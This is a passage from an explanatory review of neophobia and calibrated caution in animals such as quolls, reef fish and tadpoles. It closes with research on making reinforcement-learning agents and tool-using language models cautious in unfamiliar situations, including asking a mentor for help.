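Chance is a simpler explanation for some of the apparent types. Of the ten robins in the 2003 experiment, eight let the new colour take over at least once, so Preston's review counts 80% of them as conservative. But the new colour took over in only 35% of the populations. Suppose all ten robins had the same 35% chance of letting the new colour take over in each population. If each bird fed on four populations, about 82% would have done so at least once. So the result is not evidence that some of these robins were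 more conservative than others.

Marples and Brakefield bred distinct lines of quail, which they could not have done if the birds had differed only by chance. Some finches also visited dyed seed consistently more often than others, even though its colour changed between the two experiments. The repeatability of these visits was 0.38, but it was almost the same for visits to the usual seed (0.36), so part of the consistency may reflect appetite.

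### Objects, foods and places

There are also doubts that novelty tests in general measure a single trait. According to Greggor and colleagues, psychologists and behavioural ecologists use these tests to measure things as different as anxiety and wariness of predators, with conflicting results. The sparrows that hesitated beside new objects did not reliably hesitate to enter a new cage. Among crows, species from large flocks were less wary of objects but warier of unfamiliar jelly.

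Which Gouldian finches seem more wary depends on the kind of novelty. Black-headed birds investigate new objects more readily than red-headed ones, but they are slower to enter unfamiliar habitats and to adopt new food. This may be partly because investigating an object reflects curiosity, while entering a habitat reflects the balance of curiosity and fear.

The finch study also compared individual birds' responses to new food and new places. The delay before eating dyed seed was not significantly related to any measure of how birds responded to a new habitat. However, birds that visited the dyed seed more often on the fifth day were quicker to enter a densely planted new habitat some days later. The study compared eight measures of feeding with four of exploring, and three of the 32 pairs were significantly related. Chance alone would produce one or two, so this is weak evidence of a shared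 trait.

Weak correlations are not strong evidence against a shared trait either, because each test is noisy. If a single disposition determined every lasting difference between animals, the correlation between two tests would still be limited to

√(repeatability of one test × repeatability of the other).

In the ManyBirds data, the repeatability of an individual's neophobia score was 0.27. Two tests with that repeatability would correlate at only 0.27 even if they measured the same disposition. A study of 31 animals would have about a 30% chance of detecting that correlation, and a study would need about 105 animals to have an 80% chance.

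In a 2021 meta-analysis, Elina Takola and colleagues found that individual animals responded with moderate consistency, on average, when novel object tests were repeated. But an animal can respond consistently to new objects without responding similarly to new foods or places. The consistency could also come from something other than wariness, such as how active the animal is.

### How to settle the question

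To find out whether there are two types of eater, researchers would need to follow many animals until each accepted the new food, instead of stopping at a time limit. *Picky eaters among wild, fearful birds are influenced by social cues* (2015) describes a study that took a step in this direction by counting how many presentations each marked wild jackdaw needed. If there are two types, most animals should accept the food either very early or very late, and each should fall into the same group when tested with a second food.

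Researchers could test whether hesitation and refusal are separate by again breeding adventurous and conservative lines of quail, selecting only for how long the birds refuse a new food after first tasting it. They would raise both lines in the same conditions and time how long the chicks take to approach new objects and enter new places. If one disposition underlies all these responses, the conservative line should also be slower at both. If refusal is a separate trait, the two lines should differ only in their response to new food.

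## Whether animals show the right amount of caution

A sparrow that hesitates to eat beside a plastic egg is wary, but its hesitation doesn't show whether the caution is worth delaying a meal. To find out, researchers must make some animals more cautious than others and then expose them all to something that can kill them. A few teams have done this, mostly with young fish and tadpoles.

### Survival after a frightening start

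*Living in a risky world* describes such an experiment on whitetail damselfish from the Great Barrier Reef. Young damselfish drift in open water for about three weeks and then settle on a reef, where predators eat more than 60% of them within a day or two. The researchers caught fish that were ready to settle and added either the smell of injured damselfish or plain seawater to their tanks three times a day for four days. They then put the fish in groups of four into outdoor pools, each with some dead coral for shelter and one predator, and counted the survivors after 22 hours. The predator was either a lizardfish, which lies in wait, or a moonwrasse, which chases its prey. Fish that had been exposed to the smell of injured damselfish survived better against both predators, and the benefit seemed larger against the lizardfish.

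The high-risk fish differed from the others in more than neophobia. When an object dropped into the water beside them, they began to escape about 60% faster. They also calmed down sooner after a disturbance, and more of them had a strong habit of turning the same way round an obstacle, which may help a fish to escape. Any of these changes could have helped them survive, so their survival cannot be attributed to neophobia alone. Conditions in the pools also favoured caution, because the researchers supplied food twice and ended the trial after 22 hours, so a fish that hid all day lost very little.

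It is also unclear which group was normal. Newly caught damselfish reacted fearfully to every new smell, even almond extract, before the researchers had done anything to frighten them. Four quiet days in a tank removed this reaction. The experiment may therefore show the harm of losing natural wariness as much as the benefit of gaining more.

The researchers kept other fish in safe tanks for ten days before giving them the same four-day treatment. These fish also became neophobic, but the effect was gone a week later, whereas it lasted at least two weeks in the newly settled fish. Nobody tested whether the older fish survived better.

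In *Background level of risk and the survival of predator-naive prey*, Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues (2015) studied the survival of young reef fish in the wild. The fish had lived with either high or low risk, and some had also learned to recognise a predator. High risk and training each improved survival, with no sign that either changed the other's effect. If neophobia merely made up for not knowing the predator, high risk should have helped the untrained fish most. It seems to have helped the trained fish too, perhaps because they escaped faster. Dorfman and colleagues interpret the better survival of such fish as a sign that neophobia caused by danger is adaptive. It is good evidence that early exposure to high risk helps, but weaker evidence that avoiding new things is the reason.

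The benefit also depends on the habitat. In *Habitat degradation disrupts neophobia in juvenile coral reef fish* (2017), damselfish on live coral became neophobic after smelling alarm cues, stayed closer to shelter and survived four times as well as fish that had not smelled them. On degraded coral, the cues did not make the fish neophobic, and far more fish died, with or without the cues. Science News' *Fish lose their fear on a denuded reef* describes a similar experiment on another damselfish, in which 79% of the fish on dead coral died within 48 hours, compared with about 45% on live coral. Dead coral may also offer worse hiding places, so lost caution may not explain the whole difference.

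### When the same caution helps and harms

Caution that protects an animal from one predator can expose it to another. In *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, researchers exposed wood frog eggs to the smell of crushed tadpoles until just before hatching. Two weeks after the tadpoles hatched, each of 13 fishing spiders and 13 adult diving beetles met one tadpole from this group and one from a group that had received only water. With the spiders, which strike at the surface, the tadpoles exposed to the smell survived nearly twice as long as the others. With the beetles, they survived no longer than the others.

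In an earlier experiment with a more striking result, members of the same team exposed wood frogs to alarm cues as eggs or as tadpoles, then put them with predators.

| Predator | Stage at exposure | High-risk tadpoles that survived | Low-risk tadpoles that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle larvae | Eggs | 67% | 19% |
| Crayfish | Eggs | 62% | 87% |
| Crayfish | Tadpoles | 77% | 93% |
| Trout | Eggs | 15% | 38% |
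| Trout | Tadpoles | 22% | 41% |

Beetle larvae are common in the ponds where these frogs breed, but trout and crayfish are absent. The response to danger therefore seems to suit the local predators, but it makes matters worse when the predator is unfamiliar.

The researchers think hunting style is the reason, since beetle larvae mostly ambush their prey while trout and crayfish pursue it. But their two accounts of how the tadpoles behave are incompatible. In the earlier experiment, high-risk tadpoles moved about 12% more than the others, which would make them conspicuous to a pursuer but hard for an ambusher to seize. In the later paper, they cite unpublished data in which high-risk tadpoles moved less, and argue that this keeps them away from ambushers. The conflict might arise because the first group was exposed as tadpoles and the second as eggs.

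A well-calibrated tadpole would respond most strongly to the predators that kill the most tadpoles. Albecker and Vance-Chalcraft (2015) tested this in southern leopard frogs in *Mismatched anti-predator behavioral responses in predator-naïve larval anurans*. They measured how many tadpoles each of six predators killed, and how inexperienced tadpoles hid from or avoided them. As the title indicates, the responses did not match the danger.

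### Island tameness

Animals on remote islands often show very little caution, a trait biologists call island tameness. Scientific American's *Docile Island Animals Face Invader Threat* quotes Charles Darwin on the two kinds of birds he found on Saint Paul's Rocks, off Brazil: "I could have killed any number of them with my geological hammer."

William Cooper, Alexander Pyron and Theodore Garland combined dozens of studies that measured how close a person could come to a lizard before it fled. Live Science's *Darwin Was Right* reports that the farther an island lay from the mainland, the closer its lizards let people approach, while island size made no clear difference. Garland pointed out that scarce food could also favour staying put, because a lizard that flees has to leave its meal.

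Lizards on islands without predators may also be physically less able to escape. Semegen, Fornberg and colleagues (2025), in *What Need for Speed?*, filmed 526 Aegean wall lizards sprinting along a wooden track. Lizards from islands with cats or stone martens ran 32% faster on average than lizards from islands with no predators, and lizards that lived only with snakes, birds or rats fell in between. Only three of the islands had no predators, and inbreeding may also slow lizards on small, old islands. If the pattern is right, lizards from predator-free islands would react late to a newly arrived cat and run from it slowly.

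Island animals are not always tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58% of the lizards researchers chased on seven islands escaped, compared with 14% on the nearby peninsula. The title suggests that earlier scientists had made the island lizards hard to catch by collecting too many specimens. Fleeing from a person also differs from neophobia, since a lizard may let a person come close and still hesitate beside an unfamiliar object.

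Animals can lose their caution quickly. In 2003 conservationists moved northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators, from mainland Australia to an island without dingoes or cats. Jolly, Webb and Phillips found that after 13 generations the island quolls no longer recognised or avoided the smell of either predator (*The perils of paradise*, 2018). Mainland quolls and their captive-born offspring avoided both smells, so the difference is probably inherited. Jolly, Webb and colleagues later tried to teach island quolls to fear predators, but the training did not work (*Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*, 2020).

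Traits that an animal no longer needs usually fade slowly, so it is surprising that the island quolls lost their caution within 13 generations. Jolly and Phillips, in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, suggest that natural selection was acting against caution. The island population outgrew its food supply within four years, and when many hungry quolls compete for food, one that stops feeding to check for danger gets less to eat. Jolly and Phillips list neophobia among the habits that would become a handicap. The quolls' level of caution may have been rather well suited to the island but badly suited to the mainland, where conservationists hoped to return them.

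Such a mismatch is common when people release animals. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* attributes about 80% of unsuccessful mammal introductions in Australia to foxes and feral cats. In 2004 Samantha Bremner-Harrison and colleagues reported that captive-bred swift foxes that had responded boldly to new things were the most likely to die within months of release. *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* (Martin, 2014) reports that farmed crayfish ignored the smell of bass, and that predators in the field ate them at three times the rate of wild-caught crayfish.

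### Quolls and cane toads

Neither experience nor evolution had prepared mainland northern quolls for the highly poisonous cane toad. People brought it to Queensland in 1935, and it has since spread across northern Australia. Its toxins are very different from those of native frogs, and a single large toad can kill a quoll. Soon after the toads reached Kakadu National Park, several quoll populations there died out.

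Eating an unfamiliar frog was probably sensible for a quoll before cane toads arrived. Even if dying is 10,000 times as bad for the quoll as a meal is good, eating unfamiliar frogs benefits it on average as long as fewer than about one in 10,000 is deadly. Within a few years, the toads made deadly prey too common for this to hold. A quoll has little chance to learn from the mistake, because its first attack on a toad is often fatal.

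O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, tried to teach quolls safely not to eat toads. They fed each of 31 young captive quolls a dead toad too small to kill it, dusted with a drug that causes nausea. Another 31 received no training. When the researchers showed live toads to some of the quolls, four untrained males attacked, and so did one trained male, which let the toad go at once. No female attacked.

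The researchers put radio collars on all 62 quolls and released them where toads were common. The table gives the estimated chance that a quoll survived from one day to the next.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 88% | 58% |
| Females | 94% | 84% |

Compounded over ten days, these daily rates would give an untrained male less than a 1% chance of surviving and a trained male about a 28% chance. The true figures must be higher, because the method cannot fully separate death from leaving the study area. Confirmed poisonings are a more direct measure, but there were few of them. Toads killed at least five untrained quolls and two trained ones, all male, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. The trial is therefore good evidence that training changes how quolls respond to toads, and moderate evidence that it saves their lives.

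Male and female quolls met similar numbers of toads, but O'Donnell and colleagues describe females as more cautious with large unfamiliar prey, which males often bite without sniffing first. A cautious quoll may learn from a bad taste of toad without getting the fatal dose that a bold one gets.

Training has worked less well on a larger scale. In Kakadu, trained female quolls bred after researchers released them, and some of their children and grandchildren survived among the toads. But *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) reports a field trial in the Kimberley, in north-western Australia, in which researchers spread training baits among three wild populations and left four without. After the toads arrived, quoll numbers fell by 65% at the untreated sites and by 94% at the treated ones. Most animals had lost their aversion within 120 days. The researchers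 had not assigned the sites at random, so the baits may not have caused the steeper decline, but they plainly did not protect the quolls.

Some quolls have persisted without help. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy recorded a 73% decline across eight sites after toads arrived, but still found quolls at most of its survey sites in 2022–23. It hopes the survivors are those reluctant to eat toads and will pass this reluctance on.

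More caution towards everything new would also have saved quolls, but they would have missed out on harmless frogs and other food. Freshwater crocodiles, which cane toads also kill, can learn to avoid toads in particular. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, put out 2,395 toad carcasses with the toxin removed and a nausea-inducing chemical added. The crocodiles soon refused the toads but went on eating chicken.

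### What excessive caution costs

The harm from too much caution is harder to see than deaths from too little, because it consists of missed meals and young that are never born. The best measurement of this harm comes from fear of familiar predators. In a 2011 study, Liana Zanette and colleagues used netting and electric fences to protect the nests of wild song sparrows from predators. Throughout the breeding season they played recordings of predators to some sparrows and recordings of harmless animals to others. The sparrows that heard predators produced 40% fewer young. Constant false alarms can therefore do much more harm than delaying a meal. Such strong fear would be worthwhile only where the sparrows would lose even more young by relaxing.

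Caution towards one harmful food can spread to good food that resembles it. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, compared Australian rainbowfish that lived alongside cane toads with fish that had never met them. The fish that lived with toads avoided the poisonous toad tadpoles, but also attacked fewer native tadpoles. Fish from both groups learned to avoid edible pellets when the researchers mixed them with distasteful ones. How much of this lost food is waste depends on how well the fish can tell it from the bad food.

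The evidence on habitat is weaker. Dusang and colleagues note that neophobia may help to explain why some populations persist in towns while others do not. If so, the wariest animals are giving up a growing share of the available land, but to show that they are too cautious, someone would have to show that they would thrive there if they were bolder.

### Learning traps

An animal that starts with no fear of a food can still end up wrongly avoiding it for life. Suppose a good food tastes bad one time in five, perhaps because some of it has spoiled, and foragers give up a food if their first try is bad. A fifth of them will then avoid this food permanently, because they could only discover their mistake by eating it again.

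The opposite error, approving of a bad food, does not last because the animal keeps eating it. If a bad food tastes good one time in five, a fifth of foragers will approve of it after the first taste, but only one forager in 3,125 will have five good tastes in a row. Learning from one's own choices therefore corrects false approval but not false rejection, even when the two errors are equally common at the start.

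Jerker Denrell and James March described this bias in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They showed that learners who repeat what has gone well become biased against risky options and new ones, because an option with variable results is more likely to start badly, and a new option often goes badly until the learner has practiced.

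More patient foragers fall into the trap less often. The foragers in the table give up a food only when bad tastes outnumber good ones by a certain margin.

| Margin at which the forager gives up | Chance of ever giving up the good food | Average tries before giving up the bad food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 5 |

Trying a food several times before rejecting it does little harm if bad food is merely unpleasant. If each bad meal makes the animal ill, five of them may do more harm than giving up one good food would. Some animals in a learning trap are therefore following a sensible rule and have been unlucky.

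People fall into these traps too. In *The Limits of Learning* (2018), Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis had volunteers decide repeatedly whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees that differed in several features. Whether a bee was dangerous depended on a combination of two features, but many volunteers noticed only one of the two and avoided every bee that had it. If each feature appears in half the bees, this rule means avoiding a third of the harmless ones. Every bee these volunteers approached was harmless, so approaching bees never exposed their mistake. Volunteers who learned the outcome only when they approached were more likely to settle on the faulty rule than those who always learned it. Several changes that should have helped volunteers abandon the rule did not reliably do so.

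The volunteers' mistake does not seem to come from indifference to information. In *Exploratory Choice Reflects the Future Value of Information* (2018), Rich and Gureckis found that people try an uncertain option more readily when they expect to meet it more often, as the sampling view predicts. But this tendency helps only people who know they are uncertain, and someone whose rule has always worked sees no reason to explore.

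Researchers have created learning traps in animals many times without using the term. The flavoured water that Garcia and Koelling gave to rats and the detoxified toads used to make crocodiles ill were harmless in themselves, but the animals associated them with the illness the researchers had caused and then avoided them. How often wild animals make this mistake without an experimenter's help is unknown. Forgetting, hunger or the sight of a companion eating could all lead them to try the food again. The quolls in the Kimberley show the drawback of forgetting quickly, which is that animals also lose lessons that were correct.

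### Caution left over from the past

Learning traps come from an individual's own bad luck, but an animal can also be wrong because its caution suits an environment that no longer exists. Sean Ehlman, Pete Trimmer and Andrew Sih modelled this in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* (2019), using signal detection theory. In their model, prey that respond to cues in ways that suited their old predators meet a new one. Their response depends on how dangerous the past was and how closely the new predator's cues resemble those of the old predators.

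Suppose, as with the earlier bell curves, that an animal judges others by how alarming they look. Harmless animals score 0 on average and old predators 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Failing to avoid a predator again does 50 times as much harm as approaching a harmless animal does good, and the animal follows the rule that was best in the past. Now a new species arrives that scores 1 on average.

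| Share of past encounters that were dangerous | Old predators avoided | Old harmless animals avoided | Newcomers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 44% | 80% |
| 1% | 74% | 9% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 31% | Under 1% | 7% |

All three kinds of prey were perfectly calibrated before the newcomer arrived. But if it is a feral cat, prey from the safest place will fail to avoid it 93% of the time, and if it is a harmless tourist, prey from the most dangerous place will flee needlessly 80% of the time.

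In 2017, Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih published a related model in which an animal's decisions also depend on its energy reserves. In this model, harmless newcomers that looked dangerous, such as ecotourists, could greatly increase deaths among animals that kept their old habits, because an animal that keeps fleeing has less time to feed.

These models describe animals that have not yet adjusted. Cichlids can adjust to a change in the general level of danger within four days, whereas the island quolls did not respond even to training. The models are therefore most useful for the first encounters after a change and for dangers that kill before an animal can learn.

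### What "calibrated" can mean after a change

A quoll that eats a cane toad is showing a level of caution that suited Australia in 1900, before the toads arrived, but is too low today. Conservationists need to know whether an animal's caution suits the place where it will live. Biologists who want to know why the caution evolved need to compare it with the past environment, though nobody measured how often unfamiliar frogs poisoned quolls in the distant past.

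An animal's caution can also be judged by how well the animal uses the information it has. By that standard, a quoll that has met only harmless frogs makes no mistake when it bites its first toad. A forager that gives up a good food after several bad tastes may not be making a mistake either. Both animals' beliefs are wrong, but a better learner with the same experience might have done the same. Because this standard judges how an animal learns, one fatal outcome is poor evidence that it learns badly.

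To test whether animals' caution suits present conditions, researchers would need to raise and lower it in the same population and measure the effects over the animals' lifetimes. They could expose groups of young damselfish to alarm cues at several rates, from none to many times a day, and release them, along with untreated fish, on reefs with few or many predators. They would then record growth and breeding as well as survival, since caution may prevent most of a fish's growth without killing it.

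If the fish are well calibrated, untreated ones should leave the most offspring, and fish that the treatment has made bolder or warier should leave fewer. If untreated fish are too cautious, the bolder groups should leave more offspring than they do. The best level of caution should also be higher on the reefs with more predators.

Researchers would need large samples, because a small departure from the best level of caution does an animal very little harm. They would need nearly 1,600 fish in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 55% to 50%. The tadpole trials with spiders and beetles used 13 per group. Researchers could detect a large benefit with groups that small, but could not show that the animals' caution was close to the best.

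## How artificial agents are made cautious in unfamiliar situations

A newly caught damselfish reacts fearfully to almost any unfamiliar smell without being taught to. An artificial agent lacks this reaction unless its designers build it in or find a way for the agent to learn it. Without this caution, the agent is likely to treat a strange situation as a version of a familiar one.

### Why trained agents act confidently on things they have never seen

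Many artificial agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward for each, and come to prefer the actions that bring the most reward. To choose well, they estimate the reward for every action in every situation, including situations they have never encountered. The ordinary method does not mark which of these estimates are little more than guesses.

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, trained a program on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each image it chose one of eleven actions. Ten corresponded to the digits and earned 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh, which amounted to asking for help, always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed the program pictures of clothing. Since no digit is correct for a boot, the eleventh action was the sensible choice, but the program chose it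 less than 2% of the time.

The program picks whichever action has the highest estimate. Its estimate for asking is a steady 0.25, but its ten estimates for the digits are arbitrary when the picture shows a boot. If each independently had a 20% chance of exceeding 0.25, at least one would exceed it 89% of the time. The more options an agent has, the more likely it is to overestimate one of them and choose it over the safe action.

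A robot can fail to be cautious around things its designer didn't anticipate. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) opens with an example in which an engineer trains a robot to recognise grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Its perception system has no category for lava and produces a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary reward, so the robot may drive into it.

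### Planning for the worst

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. Their method, inverse reward design, has four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward function that produces good behaviour in the training environment, which contains no lava.
2. The robot considers many other reward functions that the designer might have had in mind. Each becomes more probable the better it rates the behaviour that the designer's version produced in training, compared with other possible behaviour.
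3. A function that punishes lava and one that ignores it rate the training behaviour equally, so both remain equally probable.
4. In a new place, the robot draws a sample of these functions and picks the route that does best under the least favourable of them.

In simulated grid worlds, robots using this method avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to penalise, even when they had no sensor for it. They did worse when the designer based the reward on labels that sorted every square into a known type of terrain. The robot infers the designer's wishes from training behaviour, which then depended on those labels instead of the raw sensor readings. This made it harder for the robot to find reward functions that matched the behaviour and to estimate their uncertainty.

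The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose a target worth 5 points lies beyond a strange surface, and nine of the ten sampled functions assign +10 to crossing the surface while one assigns −50. The worst case for crossing is −45 and the worst case for staying put is 0, so the robot stays put. It would also stay put if 99 of 100 functions assigned +10 and one assigned −50.

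Whether the robot freezes depends on what the designers treat as neutral. If they give the starting position a value of zero under every function, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. The method that worked best in the researchers' comparison set the zero point at the average behaviour from training, so the robot fell back on what it used to do. They suspected this worked because the new maps usually still offered a route like the old ones.

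Researchers had expected that a robot would eventually need to ask its designer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a robot that does this. The designer's answers about several environments narrow down the probable reward functions, and the planner then penalises routes whose reward varies widely across those that remain. The robot therefore still tends to avoid an unfamiliar object, such as a pot of gold, until the answers settle what it is worth.

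Inverse reward design deals with uncertainty about what the designer wants. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dealt with uncertainty about how the world works. Their agent starts with a large collection of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a set level, such as 95%.
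2. For every possible plan, it finds the kept model under which the plan would earn least.
3. It prefers the plan whose worst result is best.
4. It compares that result with what a mentor, such as a human expert, would probably achieve. If the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst result of zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter studied an agent that considers a set of world models and maximizes its worst-case expected reward across them. They proved that, if pessimistic enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, some model fits everything observed so far but predicts zero reward forever once the event occurs, and no experience can count against that model until then. An agent with that model in its set will therefore avoid the event, even if its designers never thought of it. This is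 neophobia in the strict sense, because the agent avoids the event only for being new.

This can require extreme pessimism. According to their theorem, the chance that the agent breaks precedent is at most the share of probability it ignores, divided by the probability it initially gave the doom-predicting model. If that initial probability was one in 1,000, a 95% pessimistic agent has no guarantee. To guarantee a risk of at most 1%, the agent must be 99.999% pessimistic.

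A fixed level of pessimism is also a crude substitute for the berry rule, which weighs the probability of harm against the size of the gain and the loss. An agent that is 95% pessimistic can never discard a model with a probability of 6%, so it will refuse something with a 6% chance of harm even if the harm is no bigger than the gain. But it may discard a model with a probability of 1% and then ignore that danger, even if the loss would be 1,000 times the gain.

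Without the mentor, this agent would stay in a learning trap if every plan might lead to zero reward, because it would have no basis for choosing. Cohen and Hutter proved that with the mentor, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor would and asks for help less and less often. It can also surpass the mentor. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent comes to choose heads more often than not, however pessimistic it is.

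These results hold only in the long run and only if the true model of the world is in the agent's collection. The calculations are also far too large to carry out except in very simple cases. Cohen and Hutter hoped that practical approximations would keep some of the benefits, but also mentioned a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Learning which actions are safe

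Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted an agent to learn to be cautious without its designers telling it which actions were safe. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same digit images, each from a different random starting point. The networks made similar predictions for digits, because they had all learned the correct answers, but different predictions for boots, which were not in the training images. They all predicted a reward of 0.25 for asking for help.

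The researchers then improved the agent's behaviour over 100 rounds. In each round they drew N networks at random, picked the k that predicted the lowest reward for the agent's current behaviour, and adjusted the behaviour to increase the reward those k predicted. Drawing 20 networks and using only the one with the lowest prediction produces a very cautious agent, while drawing ten and using all ten produces an agent that maximises the average predicted reward.

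When the most cautious agent prepared for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters, but only 2% of digits. Many of the letters it did not ask about looked like digits, such as *o* and *s*. When it had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures together, it asked about only 29% of them, probably because a network that is pessimistic about one boot may be optimistic about another, so the errors cancel out.

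In another version, asking for help was worthwhile only when a signal showed that help was available, and was the worst option otherwise. The cautious agents asked for help only when the signal was on, and chose digits with lower stakes when it was off. In a simple driving game, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but later appeared on the road. Ordinary agents nearly always drove at full speed, while cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

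The agent's caution depended on having learned what was safe. When the researchers trained the networks on only 1% of the digit images and added some noise to the rewards, planning for the worst no longer led the agent to ask for help, because the networks had not yet learned that asking reliably brought a reward.

The agent learns how to be cautious, but its designers set how cautious it is by choosing k and N. The researchers set no rewards for the new situations, so the experiments cannot show whether the agents were cautious by the right amount. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about the rewards, whereas someone driving on snow for the first time doesn't know exactly how the car will respond.

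In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to an animal's fear. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal along a pavement, and stepping into the street ended the attempt without a penalty, much as an animal that dies can't learn from its death. The researchers gave a neural network 38 short sequences of an agent approaching the street and 38 of it moving elsewhere, as a parent might warn a child. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever the similarity between its last few steps and the dangerous examples passed a threshold.

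| Version | Average steps before the attempt ended (maximum 150) |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear of a single frightening image | 61 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold | 129 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold | 135 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold | 108 |

Fear with a low or middle threshold kept the agent going somewhat longer, but all the versions performed poorly at the task. Their average reward was 0.001 or less, compared with about 0.77 for an agent that learned from an expert's policy. Sanchez and colleagues report that agents with a high threshold, which feared only close matches, found the goal most often but took more risks.

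The version that feared a single image failed because it received small penalties almost constantly, and the best way to stop them was to step into the street and end the attempt. Fear that acts as an ongoing penalty can therefore make an agent more reckless if the agent has no other way to stop it.

The experiment also doesn't test neophobia, because this agent avoids what resembles a danger it has been warned about, as animals do in Dorfman and colleagues' model. It would have no reason to avoid a danger unlike any of its 38 examples.

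### Asking for help

Asking someone who knows is a third option in the berry rule. Let c be the loss from asking, and suppose the answer is always right. Asking is better than approaching without advice when c is less than pL, the expected loss from harm, and better than refusing when c is less than (1 − p)B, the expected gain.

Suppose an agent gains 1 from a safe action, loses 50 from a harmful one, and is penalized 0.1 for asking first. It should ask whenever the probability of harm is between 0.2% and 90%. If it couldn't ask, it would have to refuse whenever that probability was above 2%. If the penalty for asking is 2, asking is never worthwhile for a single encounter, because the agent can gain at most 1. But if the agent expects ten encounters and can use the answer each time, it should ask at the first one when the probability of harm is between 4% and 80%.

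Sometimes an agent can learn that an action is a mistake only by taking it, even when the mistake is irreversible. Suppose it faces two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out which door is which only by going through one. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

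Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, an agent with access to a mentor must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But they also found that if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough for an agent to learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic, and its requests for help become rare over time.

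That result covered only the avoidance of catastrophe, which an agent might achieve without doing anything useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended it to agents that must also earn reward. Their agent works as follows:

1. It uses the mentor's past answers to predict what the mentor would do now.
2. It searches its records for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
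3. If that situation is close enough to the present one, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and records it.
4. Even in familiar situations, it occasionally asks at random, to keep improving its predictions.

A situation is therefore familiar only for a particular action. If a self-driving car has seen the mentor brake on many icy roads but never overtake on one, it could brake without asking but would have to ask before overtaking.

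Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average reward approaches that of a mentor who started from the same place, and that the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee instead compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent can do well by this measure even after wrecking a car, because the mentor could not drive it either.

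The guarantee assumes that the mentor is always available and that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation. It also assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The most demanding assumption is that the agent measures similarity perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when it is out of distribution. Plaut and colleagues describe that as a major open problem and say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

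How much the agent asks is also a problem, and it depends on how many numbers the agent needs to describe a situation. The table shows how the mathematical limit on asking behaves, leaving out constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of the first million steps on which the agent may ask | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
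| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

An agent in the real world would need far more than ten numbers. These are worst-case limits for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving it data in advance would greatly reduce how often it asks for help. The proof shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but not that a mentor could answer as many questions as it might require.

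### Telling language models when to stop

Language models that use tools, for instance to send payments or change files, already face situations their developers did not foresee. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling such models to quit when unsure would make them safer. The study ran 12 models through 144 simulated tasks in which the user's request was innocent but left out something important. For example, a user might name a delivery person who should get access to the house without making clear which of several people with that name they meant.

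Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. One did not mention quitting, one allowed the model to quit at any time, and one required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. A language model then scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17, which the researchers attribute to a "compulsion to act". The firm instruction raised it by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by just 0.03. Results differed widely between models.

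| Model | Safety, without and with the firm instruction | Helpfulness, without and with it | Tasks abandoned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
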